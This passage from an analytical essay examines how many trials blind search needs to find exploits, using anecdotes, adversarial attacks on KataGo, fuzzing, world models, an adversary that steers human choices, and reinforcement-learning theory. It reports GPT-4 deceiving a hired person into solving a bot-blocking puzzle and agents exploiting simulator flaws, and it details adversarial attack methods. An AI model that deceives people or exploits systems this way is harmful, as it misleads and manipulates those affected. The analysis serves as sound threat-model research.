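In a second anecdote, a reinforcement-learning controller for a tokamak, a fusion reactor that confines hot plasma with magnets, held the plasma stable with coils that engineers had installed for another purpose. This strained the machine so much that the physicists asked the team not to do it again. Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) explain in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* that their controllers learned in a simulator and then ran on the reactor without further training, so none of the search's trials took place on the reactor.

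Two other anecdotes do not clearly show search exploiting a physical system. In one, a robot claw moved between the camera and an object so that it appeared to be grasping the object, but Dharna and colleagues do not say whether the claw was real or simulated. In the other, a program designed an unexpected experiment in quantum optics, but it tested its designs in a numerical simulator. The collection also includes a case in which GPT-4, a language model, deceived a real person it had hired into solving a puzzle meant to keep out bots. However, researchers had suggested hiring somebody, and the model drew on extensive prior knowledge.

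The count of one in 26 shows that the evidence for physical exploits by blind search rests on very few experiments, whereas there are many examples from software. It is not a success rate for blind search on hardware, because Dharna and colleagues collected surprising stories rather than a random sample of experiments. Estimating that rate would also require data on the hardware searches that found nothing, and these rarely become anecdotes. Most of the contributors work with software, and none of the 16 newly gathered anecdotes describes trials on hardware, which may mean only that few researchers run such searches. The collection is also incomplete, since it leaves out Thompson's chip.

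### Conditions the successful searches shared

The two electronic experiments and the bacteria have little in common as physical systems. As targets for blind search, they are much more alike.

| | Chip that told two tones apart | Transistor oscillators | Bacteria and citrate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per trial | 5 seconds | About 8 milliseconds | About 4 hours per generation, with many cells in parallel |
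| Feedback | Difference between average output voltages | Amplitude, frequency and steadiness | Number of descendants |
| Reset | An electronic reset before each trial | New switch settings, though some charge could remain | None needed, because each division produces a new cell |
| Result of a failed trial | A low score | A low score | One cell dies or leaves fewer descendants |

The time per trial mattered because it limited how many trials the searchers could run. If each test of the chip had taken an hour, the same 250,000 trials would have taken more than 28 years. The bacteria example shows that fast trials are not strictly necessary when the target is easy to copy and huge numbers of trials can run at the same time.

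Graded feedback is the only one of the four conditions that the experimenters removed as a test. Both electronic searches failed when small early improvements did not raise the score, although the hardware was just as fast and just as easy to reset. They failed because the number of trials a search needs can rise enormously when partial progress doesn't affect the score. A target that is quick and harmless to test can therefore still be out of reach if the results don't show which attempts came close.

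Thompson reset his chip before every test to clear any effects of the previous circuit, which kept the trials comparable. The transistor board had no guaranteed way to clear such effects, and some of its circuits came to depend on the order in which the computer set the switches.

Failure was harmless partly because Thompson's chip was designed with one-way internal connections, so no configuration could damage it by joining two outputs together. If one circuit in a thousand had destroyed the chip, the search would have used up about 250 chips. No one tried to stop the search or punish failed attempts either, whereas the owner of a bank or a computer network would.

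In the electronic cases, people selected the hardware, connected the instruments and rewrote the scoring rule when it failed. The algorithms searched blindly, but their designers understood enough electronics to recognise a dead end and to score a useful first step as progress. An attacker who doesn't understand the target would need another source for such a score.

These experiments refute the claim that blind search cannot find exploits in physical systems, but they are compatible with the claim that it rarely will, because few targets are so easy to test. The radio result suggests caution in deciding which targets those are, because the search exploited nearby computers through trials on the motherboard alone. The motherboard met all the conditions, but the computers, which supplied the signal, were not part of the experiment, and nobody had made them easy to test.

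## The case that the search can run on a copy or a model instead

Query cost limits only the trials a searcher runs on the target itself, not those it runs on a copy or a model. A burglar who buys the same type of safe that a shop uses can practise on it at home for months without the shop's owner noticing. If AI systems can search in this way, the third premise of the argument against blind search is false, because they can learn about a target without querying it.

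The approach depends on the probability *q* that an exploit found on a substitute also works on the real target. If the target allows repeated attempts and each new exploit has the same independent chance of working, the searcher needs 1/*q* attempts on average, which is about 1.4 when *q* is 0.7 and 20 when *q* is 0.05. If the target allows only one attempt, the chance of success is *q*, however long the search on the substitute took.

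### Fuzzing a copy of a program

Software is the easiest target to copy. Security testers use this in fuzzing, which means feeding a program altered inputs until it fails. The tester installs the program on their own computer and supplies a few valid inputs, such as image files for an image viewer. The fuzzer flips bits, deletes or repeats parts of the inputs, joins pieces of different inputs together, and runs the program on each result. A trial usually takes a fraction of a second, a crash harms nothing, and restarting the program restores its starting state.

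Many fuzzers insert counters into the program to record which parts of the code each input reaches, because crashes alone would give only all-or-nothing feedback. If an altered file reaches code that no earlier file had reached, the fuzzer keeps the file and alters it further. This gives the search graded feedback even when no file crashes the program. A stranger who sent the same files to a company's server would learn little more than whether the server replied.

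OSS-Fuzz, a service that Google has run for open-source software since 2016, has found tens of thousands of bugs in this way. Many are security flaws, but turning a crash into an exploit that gives control over a computer usually takes further work by somebody who understands the program.

Even on a copy, the search needs more and more computing to find each new bug. In "Fuzzing: On the Exponential Cost of Vulnerability Discovery" (2020), Marcel Böhme and Brandon Falk measured how fuzzing scales. With twice as many machines, a fuzzer found the same bugs in about half the time, but to find more bugs in the same time, it needed exponentially more machines. If each further bug requires doubling the number of machines, ten further bugs require about 1,000 times as many. A fuzzer first finds the bugs that many inputs trigger, and an ever smaller share of inputs triggers the remaining ones. Defenders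 can also run fuzzers and fix what they find, so an attacker with the same tools is left mostly with the bugs that take the most computing to find.

### A million games against a copy of KataGo

A copy can also help a searcher find an entire strategy. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. Go players take turns placing stones and capture an opponent's stones by surrounding them. KataGo uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate who is winning, and it also searches through possible continuations. Researchers measure the amount of search in "visits" per move. With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

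The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights, the numbers that determine its output. The copy of KataGo they played against did not change in response to their games. Anyone who can download or buy a program and run it has this kind of access.

The attacking program began with random play and learned from games against the copy of KataGo. When it searched ahead on its own turn, it used the copy's network to predict KataGo's replies. At first it lost almost every game, so it could learn little from wins and losses alone. It therefore also learned from each game, including those it lost, to predict details such as which player would control each point on the board.

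The researchers made the opponent stronger in 28 stages, from an early version of KataGo that did no search to the latest version at 131,072 visits. The attacker moved to the next stage when it won more than half of its games, or three-quarters in the later stages. KataGo's developer had published versions from throughout its training, which gave the researchers a series of weaker opponents that few real targets would provide.

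The first attacker needed about 92,000 games to reach a win rate of 99.9 percent against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. The researchers then barred the copy of KataGo from passing early, and the attacker lost its next 1,000 games.

They repeated the search against this altered copy. After about 1.01 million games, a new attacker had learned to draw KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then capture it. The attacker beat the unaltered KataGo in 97.3 percent of 1,000 games at 4,096 visits. At 10 million visits, where one move can take over an hour on high-end home hardware, it still won 72 percent of 50 games. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99 percent for most of the game, and this estimate often fell sharply only one move before the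 capture. The attacker was otherwise a poor player and lost to amateurs.

Training this attacker took 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The same search would hardly have been possible without a copy, because a million half-hour games against a single bot on a public server would take about 57 years, and the bot's operator could notice the attack in that time.

One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the trick by studying the attacker's games and then used it by hand against a top-ranked KataGo bot that someone else was running on a public server. The researcher won more than 90 percent of the games, and won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would almost guarantee a human professional the win.

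The attacking program did much worse against other targets, partly because it still used KataGo's network to predict their replies. It won 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. But human players who understood the weakness that blind search had found in KataGo could use it to beat both programs reliably.

### New attacks on the defended versions

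In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08 percent of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the old attacker won none of 50 games against a version of KataGo that used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against a copy of the defended version, and the attacker won 47 percent of its games at 4,096 visits.

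Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested more extensive defences. They tested a version of KataGo that had by then trained much more on ring positions. They also ran nine rounds in which a defender trained against the latest attacker and an attacker trained against the latest defender. They built a third Go program on a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the type of neural network that KataGo uses. New attackers could beat all of these programs, though not equally often.

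| Defended program | Its visits per move | Win rate of a new attacker |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo at the end of 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo in May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Final defender from the nine rounds, against a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| The same defender, against the last attacker from the rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision-transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

These rates depend heavily on how much the defender searches. The attacker that won 81 percent of its games at 512 visits won only 4 percent at 4,096. However, the researchers put the threshold for superhuman play at 64 visits, so the defender was already very strong at 512. Instead of using a ring, the attacker that won 91 percent set up positions in which KataGo gave away two stones for no reason, and a rule against repeating positions then stopped KataGo from taking a stone back.

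Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing power as training the defenders against attacks that had already been found. But the defences did not work against slightly different rings, even though people find these no harder to deal with. An attacker could therefore start again from a new copy and find a variant that worked.

All of these new attackers trained on a copy of the version they had to beat. A defender can make this harder by not giving out copies or by changing the system during the attack. Tseng and colleagues suggest the second approach for future research.

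### Minecraft learned from recordings

A searcher who can't copy a factory or a street like a program may still be able to record it and train a network to predict what happens there. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, tried this with the video game Minecraft. Their agent, Dreamer 4, had to start with nothing and find a diamond, which requires gathering materials and making progressively better tools. This takes an experienced player about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

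Dreamer 4 did not play the game at all during training. It learned from 2,541 hours of video of contractors playing, along with a record of their actions and of events such as making a tool. The training had three stages:

1. A network learned to predict the next video frame from the previous frames and the player's actions.
2. The same network learned to predict what the contractors would do in a given task and what reward would follow.
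3. The agent practised inside the network. Each practice run started from a recorded situation, the agent chose actions, and the network produced the resulting frames and rewards.

In the third stage, training adjusts the policy to reduce

*L* = (1 − α) *M*₋ − α *M*₊ + β *K*.

*M*₊ is the average log-probability that the policy gives to actions in situations that turned out at least as well as the network predicted, and *M*₋ is the same average for those that turned out worse. *K* measures how far the policy has moved from one that imitates the contractors. With α at 0.5 and β at 0.3, reducing *L* makes successful actions more likely and unsuccessful ones less likely, while keeping the agent close to human play.

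Hafner and colleagues then ran the agent in the real game for 1,000 one-hour episodes, each in a new random world. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90 percent of them, made an iron pickaxe in 29 percent, and found diamonds in 0.7 percent. Another agent, which started from a pretrained model of images and text and imitated the same recordings, made an iron pickaxe in 11 percent.

This shows that practice inside a learned model can produce long sequences of actions that work on the real target on the first attempt, though rarely for the hardest goal. It is weaker evidence about exploits, because the term *K* steers the agent away from unusual actions, much as pessimism does in other methods that learn from recorded data. A search for exploits would have to reduce β, and would then depend more on the model's predictions about actions the contractors never took.

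The model also did not reduce the amount of experience needed. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes an earlier Dreamer agent that played the game itself, without human recordings, and found diamonds within 100 million steps. If a step is one of the game's 20 frames per second, this is about 58 days of play, whereas the contractors' recordings amount to about 106 days. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that the main difference was that competent people playing normally gathered the experience, instead of an untrained program learning from its own mistakes. That difference would matter a great deal on a road or in a hospital, where such mistakes could hurt people.

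The model was not much faster than the game either, producing 21 frames per second on a single high-end chip. But a searcher can run many copies of the model at once, and mistakes inside it harm nobody.

### People predicted by a network

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, applied the same idea to people. They wanted to train a program (an "adversary") to steer people's choices. In principle, the adversary could have learned by trial and error on volunteers, but the researchers considered this unfeasible because people respond slowly and training needs a very large number of samples.

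In one of their experiments, a person repeatedly chose between a square on the left of a screen and one on the right. After each choice, a smiley or sad face showed whether it had earned a reward. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares, if any, would give a reward. It aimed to make the person choose one square, the target, as often as possible. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the session, so it could not assign more to the target.

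The researchers first fitted a neural network to existing data from 484 people who had done a similar task without an adversary. The network learned to predict a person's next choice from their earlier choices and rewards. The adversary then trained by reinforcement learning against this fixed network and earned a reward whenever the network chose the target.

Finally, the researchers tested the adversary on 157 new people recruited online. On average, they chose the target 70 percent of the time, compared with an expected 50 percent if they had no preference. The network had chosen it 76.4 percent of the time.

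Further simulations showed that the adversary tended to assign rewards to the target when the person was likely to choose it, and to the other square when the person was unlikely to choose that one. People therefore saw many of the target's rewards and missed many of the others. During the real sessions, the fitted network tracked each person's choices so that the adversary could time the rewards.

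The adversary could not practise on the people it was tested on, so each was close to a one-shot target. It had made all its failed attempts on the network, whose data came from people doing an ordinary task. They had no reason to suspect that anyone would use their choices to manipulate others.

The result is still far from manipulation in everyday life. The choices mattered little, and the adversary controlled every reward a person could receive. A salesperson or fraudster controls much less, and people can ask someone else for advice or walk away. The researchers also succeeded in two other tasks, one on withholding a response and one on exchanging money. The goal of one adversary in the money task was a fair outcome, so the method can also serve harmless purposes.

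### Exploits that work only on the substitute

A search rewarded for its score on a substitute will exploit the substitute's errors as readily as real loopholes. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber encountered this in *World Models* (2018). They trained a network on recordings of random play in a version of the shooting game Doom, in which the player has to dodge fireballs. They then trained an agent inside the network. The agent found ways of moving that kept the simulated monsters from firing, or made fireballs disappear as they formed. The real game did not have these flaws, so the agent did badly there. Ha and Schmidhuber reduced the problem by making the network's predictions more random, which made its errors harder to exploit.

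Even a nearly exact copy can mislead a search. When Wang and colleagues barred KataGo from passing early, they accidentally weakened it in some positions where passing was the best move, because the altered copy had to make a losing move instead. One of their attackers learned to set up such positions, and it regularly beat the altered copy but lost to the original.

In Dezfouli and colleagues' experiments, the adversary's success fell from 76.4 percent on the network to 70 percent on people, which gives an idea of the transfer gap for a learned model. The fall was only from 73.8 to 73.4 percent in an earlier test, where the researchers had fitted a network to 1,000 simulated learners that all followed the same simple rule. People are harder to predict than a simple rule, and the researchers suggest that the people in the test may also have differed from those whose data trained the network.

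Substitutes can also lack loopholes that the real target has, just as the simulated versions of the evolved oscillators did not oscillate. Yang notes that scientific simulators often differ from real experiments because they leave out some of the complexity.

A learned model can do better because it can capture regularities nobody has noticed, provided they appear in the recordings. The network fitted to human choices contained a weakness that no one had programmed. But when Hafner and colleagues trained their model only on video of Minecraft's main world, it did badly at predicting the Nether, an underworld full of lava. Adding video of the game's other worlds helped greatly, even without a record of what the players there had pressed. By two measures of image accuracy, the added video gave 76 and 80 percent of the improvement that came from having the actions for every world. A searcher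 may therefore need only to watch a target rather than act on it, but somebody must have recorded something similar to the exploit.

A few real trials can help correct a model. Yang proposes using their results to improve both the model's predictions and the agent, which then continues practising on the improved model. She also suggests that the model should predict the resources each action would take, so that the agent can first try those that take the least. A failed exploit would then show a searcher where the model was wrong, but this helps only if the searcher can try the target again.

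Researchers disagree about how accurate such models can become. Jeen contrasts the "big world hypothesis", that the world will always be too large and complex to model accurately, with the "platonic representation hypothesis", that deep networks will continue to converge on a shared statistical model of reality. The first implies that some transfer gap will always remain, and the second that the gap should shrink as models improve.

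### Whether this is still blind search

Defenders of the argument from query cost can reply that most of these successes don't count against it. Dreamer 4 had a world model of Minecraft, and the adversary that steered people's choices had a model of human behaviour. Even the KataGo attacker used a copy of its opponent's network to predict replies. In each case, people supplied knowledge before the search began, by recording skilled players, collecting data on choices or choosing the design of a network. On this view, the results show only that search works well with a world model, which is consistent with the argument.

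The opposing answer is that a copy or model can contain a flaw that nobody understands. The Go program KataGo had been public since 2019 and many people, including professional players, had used it, but the researchers knew of no one who had exploited the ring weakness before. The attacking program found it by playing, losing and adjusting, without being told where to look. People worked out afterwards what the program was doing.

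The search may not need to predict the opponent's moves either. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) contrasts the KataGo attack with MADRID, a method that searches for situations in which trained agents fail. MADRID does not train an attacker or use gradients, the calculations used to adjust a learning system's weights.

The second answer is convincing for exact copies. Running a copied program is a real trial, not a prediction of what the original would do. A simple fuzzer run on a copy is blind search by any reasonable definition, and it finds real flaws. For learned models the first answer is better, since the searcher and the model together can predict the results of their actions, even if the searcher alone cannot.

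The argument from query cost applies only to searchers that have neither a copy of the target nor enough recordings to build a model of it. This excludes much commercial and open-source software, because its makers distribute copies to anyone who wants them. The argument still covers a bank's internal fraud checks, as long as outsiders cannot obtain the software or see enough of its decisions to imitate it.

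## How many trials blind search needs and how many it can survive

A blind searcher that has no copy of its target must run every trial on the target itself. Its chance of success depends on how many trials the exploit takes and how many it can run before the target breaks, an alarm goes off or its money runs out. Elementary probability gives rough estimates of both numbers.

### The chance of success and the average wait

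Suppose that every trial has the same probability *p* of finding the exploit, whatever happened before. All of *n* trials fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The average number of trials up to and including the first success is 1/*p*. To see why, call this average *E*. The searcher always makes one trial. With probability 1 − *p* that trial fails, and the searcher is back where it started, with another *E* trials to go on average. Therefore *E* = 1 + (1 − *p*)*E*, which gives *E* = 1/*p*.

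If the chance of success per trial, *p*, is 0.001, the first success takes an average of 1,000 trials, but the chance of success within 1,000 trials is only about 63 percent. A 95 percent chance takes 2,995 trials and a 99 percent chance takes 4,603. An exploit that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many trials, which is one reason a fuzzer needs more trials to find each further bug than it needed for the last.

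These formulas describe a searcher that may repeat its mistakes. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give the average for one that never tries the same thing twice but has no clue where to look. If there are *N* possible attempts and *m* of them work, it needs

(*N* + 1) / (*m* + 1)

trials on average. With a million possible attempts and one exploit, this is about 500,000, half as many as a searcher without a memory needs. With 99 exploits, it is about 10,000. Fixing 50 of the 99 would only double the wait to 20,000, so an owner who removes many flaws from a target may gain little protection if many remain.

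Nobody knows *p* or *m* in advance for a real target. The formulas are therefore better for comparing kinds of target than for predicting how long a particular search will take.

### Steps, options and feedback

Many exploits take several steps in the right order. Suppose an exploit has *k* steps with *b* options each, only one of which is right. If the target reveals only whether the whole sequence worked, a searcher may have to try all *b*ᵏ sequences. If the target reveals whether each step was right, the searcher can work out one step at a time and needs at most *k* × *b* trials.

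A six-digit door code has 1,000,000 possible values. If the keypad shows a red light only after all six digits, a burglar may have to try every one of them. If the light comes on as soon as a digit is wrong, the burglar can enter the digits already worked out, guess the next one, and start again when the light turns red. This takes at most 60 trials and about 30 on average.

| Time per trial | 1,000,000 trials (feedback only on complete success) | 60 trials (feedback after each step) |
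|---|---|---|
| 8 milliseconds | About 2.2 hours | About half a second |
| 5 minutes | About 9.5 years | 5 hours |
| 1 day | About 2,700 years | 60 days |

Each test on the transistor board that produced the evolved radio took eight milliseconds. At that speed, a search can try a million sequences in a morning, so it doesn't need feedback on each step. If each trial takes a day, as with an overnight bacterial culture, only a search with feedback on each step finishes within a lifetime.

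Faster trials help less than they appear to in the table, because under all-or-nothing feedback each added step multiplies the number of trials needed. An 8-millisecond trial is about 11 million times as fast as a one-day trial, but seven extra steps with ten options each cancel almost all of this advantage. At 8 milliseconds per trial, a twelve-step exploit with ten options per step would take about 250 years to find. With feedback after each step, it would take at most 120 trials, or about one second.

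Feedback helps even when it doesn't come after every step. If the keypad responds after every second digit, the burglar needs at most 300 trials, and if it responds after every third, at most 2,000. A few signs of progress remove most of the difficulty, which is why the search for an oscillator could start once the experimenters rewarded even noise.

Searchers can save time by working in parallel. If 1,000 burglars each try codes on their own keypad, and all the keypads accept the same code, a million five-minute trials take about three and a half days instead of 9.5 years. But the burglars still make a million trials between them, so the total work is the same.

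When feedback comes step by step, finishing sooner can even take more trials in total, because a searcher who doesn't wait for early results can't use them to rule out later trials. If each trial takes a day and the code has six digits, ten burglars can test all ten options for the next digit at once and finish in six days with 60 trials. A hundred burglars can test two digits at once and finish in three days, but this takes up to 300 trials. A million burglars can finish in one day, but only by trying all million codes.

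### Combination locks in reinforcement learning

Researchers use the same kind of lock to prove how inefficient reinforcement learning can be. The textbook *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) presents it as a chain of *H* steps with two actions at each step. The good action moves the agent along the chain, and the bad one ends the attempt. Only the good action at the last step earns a reward. An agent that acts at random earns it with probability 2⁻ᴴ, so it needs around 2ᴴ attempts, which is about a million for 20 steps and a trillion for 40.

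The popular ε-greedy method usually takes the action that has earned the highest reward so far and explores by occasionally taking a random one. On the lock, every attempt earns zero reward until the first complete success, so no action looks better than any other. *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that an ε-greedy agent whose reward estimates all start at zero therefore takes each of the two actions with probability ½.

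The odds can be far worse than this. *Kinematic State Abstraction and Provably Efficient Rich-Observation Reinforcement Learning* (2019) introduces a "diabolical combination lock" to test an exploration algorithm. Its hardest version has 100 steps, ten possible actions at each step, and rewards that lead the agent away from the right path. Random actions earn the best reward with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰. A computer making a billion attempts every second since the Big Bang would have made fewer than 10²⁷.

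An agent needs far fewer attempts if it can see how far along the chain it is and uses this information. One approach is "optimism", which treats an untried action as if it might lead to a high reward. The agent repeats the steps it already knows and tries something new at the first step it is unsure about. Each wrong guess ends one attempt but reveals the good action for that step. A 20-step lock therefore takes at most 21 attempts instead of about a million.

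Dann and Brunskill (2015), in *Sample Complexity of Episodic Fixed-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general version for problems with a limited number of situations. They consider an agent that must come within ε of the best possible average reward with probability at least 1 − δ. Leaving out logarithmic and constant factors, it needs no more than about

(*S*² × *A* × *H*² / ε²) × ln(1/δ)

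attempts, where *S* is the number of situations, *A* the number of actions and *H* the number of steps. They also prove that no method can improve on this by much more than a factor of *S* in every such problem. If the lock grows from 20 to 40 steps, the bound rises about fifteenfold, while the number of random attempts rises a millionfold.

However, the agent must be able to recognise its situation. *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (2022) describes a lock that shows the same uninformative signal at every step before the last, so the agent can learn what a sequence of actions yields only by trying it. *PAC Reinforcement Learning with Rich Observations* (Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and Langford, 2016) proves that any algorithm needs around *K*ᴴ/ε² attempts on at least one problem of this kind, where *K* is the number of actions.

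This result covers all algorithms, including ones that reason perfectly, as long as they know nothing useful about the answer in advance. If attempts reveal nothing until the last step, reasoning about them doesn't help. A burglar who knows the owner's birthday may still guess the code quickly, but he would be relying on prior knowledge rather than learning more from each trial.

Other problems are hard mainly for agents without a world model. *Model-based RL in Contextual Decision Processes* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) compares two kinds of algorithm on a constructed family of up to 2ᴴ environments. The model-based algorithm starts with a list of candidate models, one of which is correct, and needs a number of attempts that grows only as a power of *H*. A model-free algorithm, as the paper defines it, receives information about each situation only through the values or actions that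 a set of candidate strategies assigns to it. If it makes far fewer than 2ᴴ attempts, then in at least one of the environments it has at least a one in three chance of ending up with a strategy whose average reward is below the best achievable by more than half the maximum reward.

This is good theoretical support for the claim that search without a world model needs too many trials, but Sun and colleagues attach important conditions. The model-based algorithm must start with the correct model on its list, a strong assumption for a real target. A model-free algorithm with a richer set of candidates may obtain the missing information and escape the bound. They also cite work that found almost no difference between the two kinds of algorithm in small problems where the agent recognises every situation. A world model can save an exponential number of trials, but an agent doesn't always need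 one to avoid exponential search.

### Winning NetHack by chance

Trials in the game NetHack take almost no compute, but final victory is too rare to serve as a reward. A winning game takes tens of thousands of moves. For a rough estimate, suppose only 50 of them mattered and each was a choice between two actions. An agent that chose at random would win about once in 10¹⁵ games. At 1,000 games a second, roughly the rate in the hide-and-seek experiment, its first win would take about 36,000 years. The real game has many winning routes, which improves the odds, but it also has far more than 50 decisions that can kill the player.

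The game would look like an easy target if query cost were the only concern. Rewarding the running score makes the game easier to learn from, but it also changes what the search looks for, as shown by the agents that stayed on the early levels. Dharna and colleagues also mention a program that sought out drug-induced hallucinations inside a video game, which made it falsely appear successful.

The same difference applies to exploits. Trying to open a vault is like trying to win NetHack. In a search for a higher score, however, each small gain can lead to a larger one. Blind search is therefore more dangerous where someone has set it to improve a graded measure, such as profit or time spent on a website, than where it must guess a secret and wrong guesses reveal nothing about how close they were.

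### What the no-free-lunch theorem implies

The no-free-lunch theorem shows that all search methods perform equally well on average if every possible assignment of scores to attempts is equally likely. It applies to a searcher that chooses among a finite number of attempts, never repeats one, and learns only the score of each. Under these conditions, a method that moves towards higher scores finds the best attempt no sooner, on average, than one that moves away from them. The theorem might seem to prove that blind search is hopeless, and Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016), in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, note that people often cite it as proof that no search method can work well on every kind of problem.

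This is because in such a world the scores seen so far don't help predict the rest. If one attempt scored 90 and a similar one scored 91, a third similar attempt would be no more promising than a random one. Searching then means trying the possibilities in any order.

Real problems are seldom like this. Igel and Toussaint explain that, for a set of equally likely problems, the theorem holds only if shuffling the scores among the attempts always produces another problem in the set. With four possible attempts and two possible scores, there are 16 problems, which can form 65,535 sets, and only 31 of those sets meet this condition. The proportion shrinks rapidly as the number of possible attempts or scores grows.

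They also show that ordinary facts about a target are enough to break the condition. For example, it fails if a small change to an attempt can change the score only by a limited amount. Turning a radio dial slightly changes the reception slightly, but shuffling the dial positions at random would put perfect reception next to silence. The condition also fails if a problem has fewer than the maximum possible number of local peaks, which are attempts that every small change makes worse.

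But search can still be hard when the theorem doesn't hold. We then know only that some method beats another by some measure, perhaps by a tiny margin. Igel and Toussaint call this a "Free Appetizer" rather than a free lunch.

Everitt and his co-authors investigate how large the advantage could be if simple problems are more likely than complex ones. They give each problem a weight proportional to 2⁻ᴷ, where *K* is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces it. Some search methods then do better than others, but for every method the average number of trials still grows in proportion to the number of possible attempts.

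The cause is the needle-in-a-haystack problem, in which one attempt scores 1 and all the others score 0. Such a problem is simple to describe, because specifying the needle's position among a million attempts takes about 20 bits, whereas a random list of a million zeros and ones takes about a million. The needle is still hard to find, because every search method needs about 500,000 trials on average if all positions are equally likely. The six-digit door code is an example. Everitt and colleagues caution against too much pessimism, however, because the constant in their result may be extremely small. For a search algorithm whose description takes 100 bits, it could be around 2⁻¹⁰⁰, too small to matter in practice.

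*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023) argues that real learning problems share much of their structure and that neural networks are well suited to it. This is more encouraging for prediction than for blind search. Everitt and his co-authors point out that a preference for simple explanations is in theory an excellent basis for predicting a sequence, but doesn't tell a searcher where to find a rare solution. An agent that learns a model of its target can use many kinds of regularity, while a blind searcher benefits only if the scores of past attempts point towards better ones.

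The theorem alone therefore supports neither side. Whether blind search can work on a target depends largely on whether near misses score better than wild guesses. They did on Thompson's chip, but a good password check deliberately rejects a password with one wrong letter in the same way as complete nonsense.

### Failures that end the search

The calculations so far assume that a searcher can always try again after a failure. Suppose instead that each trial succeeds with probability *p*, ends the search with probability *h*, and otherwise changes nothing. A fatal failure might destroy the target, alert its owner or expose the searcher. Let *Q* be the chance of eventual success. The searcher either succeeds at once or survives a harmless failure and faces the same chance again, so

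*Q* = *p* + (1 − *p* − *h*) *Q*,

which gives

*Q* = *p* / (*p* + *h*).

If *p* is 0.0001 and *h* is 0.01, *Q* is about 1 percent. Finding the exploit would take 10,000 trials on average, but the search lasts only about 99. Because *Q* doesn't depend on the speed or price of a trial, a searcher with unlimited time and money would still fail about 99 times out of 100.

Feedback also makes a searcher much more likely to succeed before being caught. Suppose every wrong entry on the keypad carries a 1 percent risk of arrest. If a red light comes on after each wrong digit, the burglar has about a 55 percent chance of escaping arrest even if finding the code takes all 60 trials. If the light comes on only after the sixth digit, the chance of finding the code before an arrest is about 0.01 percent. To have an even chance of surviving a million trials, a searcher needs a risk below about one in 1.4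 million per trial.

Many independent searchers can succeed where one would almost certainly fail. If *m* of them each have the same chance *Q*, at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − *Q*)ᵐ.

With *Q* at about 1 percent, 500 searchers have about a 99 percent chance that at least one of them finds the exploit. If they take turns and stop at the first success, they suffer *h*/*p* = 100 fatal failures on average, and still make an average of 10,000 trials in total. Fatal failures therefore increase the number of searchers needed without increasing the average number of trials.

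A cash machine that keeps a bank card after three wrong PINs, for example, gives a thief a 3 in 10,000 chance of guessing the PIN, if the owner picked the four digits at random. This protects each customer well, but a thief with 10,000 stolen cards has about a 95 percent chance of getting into at least one account, so the bank can still lose money.

All this assumes that one searcher's failure doesn't affect the others. If one fatal failure alerts every target and the 500 searchers take turns, their combined chance of success is still about 1 percent, because the first alarm ends the search for all of them. If all 500 make their first attempt before the warning can spread, the chance is about 5 percent. Owners who report attacks to one another can therefore do more to stop a large search than owners who each tighten their own limits, as long as the reports spread faster than the attacks.

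Real failures usually fall between these extremes. A software company that notices an attack on one customer may send a fix to all its customers, but some will install it late. Searchers can also share what they learn, which the formula leaves out. If searchers that fail harmlessly report which attempts came close, *p* rises over time, and the group may need far fewer than 10,000 trials.

### Agents that try everything

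Some agents have to keep exploring no matter how much they have learned. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that if such an agent has repeated opportunities to destroy itself, it will eventually be destroyed or lose the ability to destroy itself.

They consider an agent that lives in one environment without resets and receives a reward between 0 and 1 at every step. The agent is "strongly asymptotically optimal" if, in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, its prospects eventually become as good as its current position allows. Even an agent in a trap that offers no further rewards counts as optimal, because nothing it could do from there would help.

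The proof also assumes No Heaven, which means that no course of action in the actual environment has a value that approaches the maximum. Such a value would mean near-perfect rewards from then on. The theorem is that, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event becomes inaccessible if the agent eventually stops meeting recognisable situations in which some fixed course of action would have at least a certain chance of causing it. Cohen and his co-authors call an agent incapacitated if its own destruction becomes inaccessible, since capable agents in the real world, such as people or autopilots, can normally destroy themselves.

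The proof has two steps:

1. The agent must try everything again and again. Suppose that it had tried some course of action 50 times and then gave it up for good. There is a possible environment that looks identical so far but gives perfect rewards forever after the 51st try. An agent that has to become optimal in every environment cannot ignore this possibility, and the same reasoning applies after any number of tries.
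2. If destruction stays accessible, some of these courses of action have at least a chance ε of causing it. The agent survives *j* such attempts with probability at most (1 − ε)ʲ, which falls towards zero as *j* grows.

The second step uses the formula for the probability of at least one success in *n* trials, counting the agent's destruction as the "success". If the agent keeps trying, a rare accident becomes as certain in the long run as a rare discovery.

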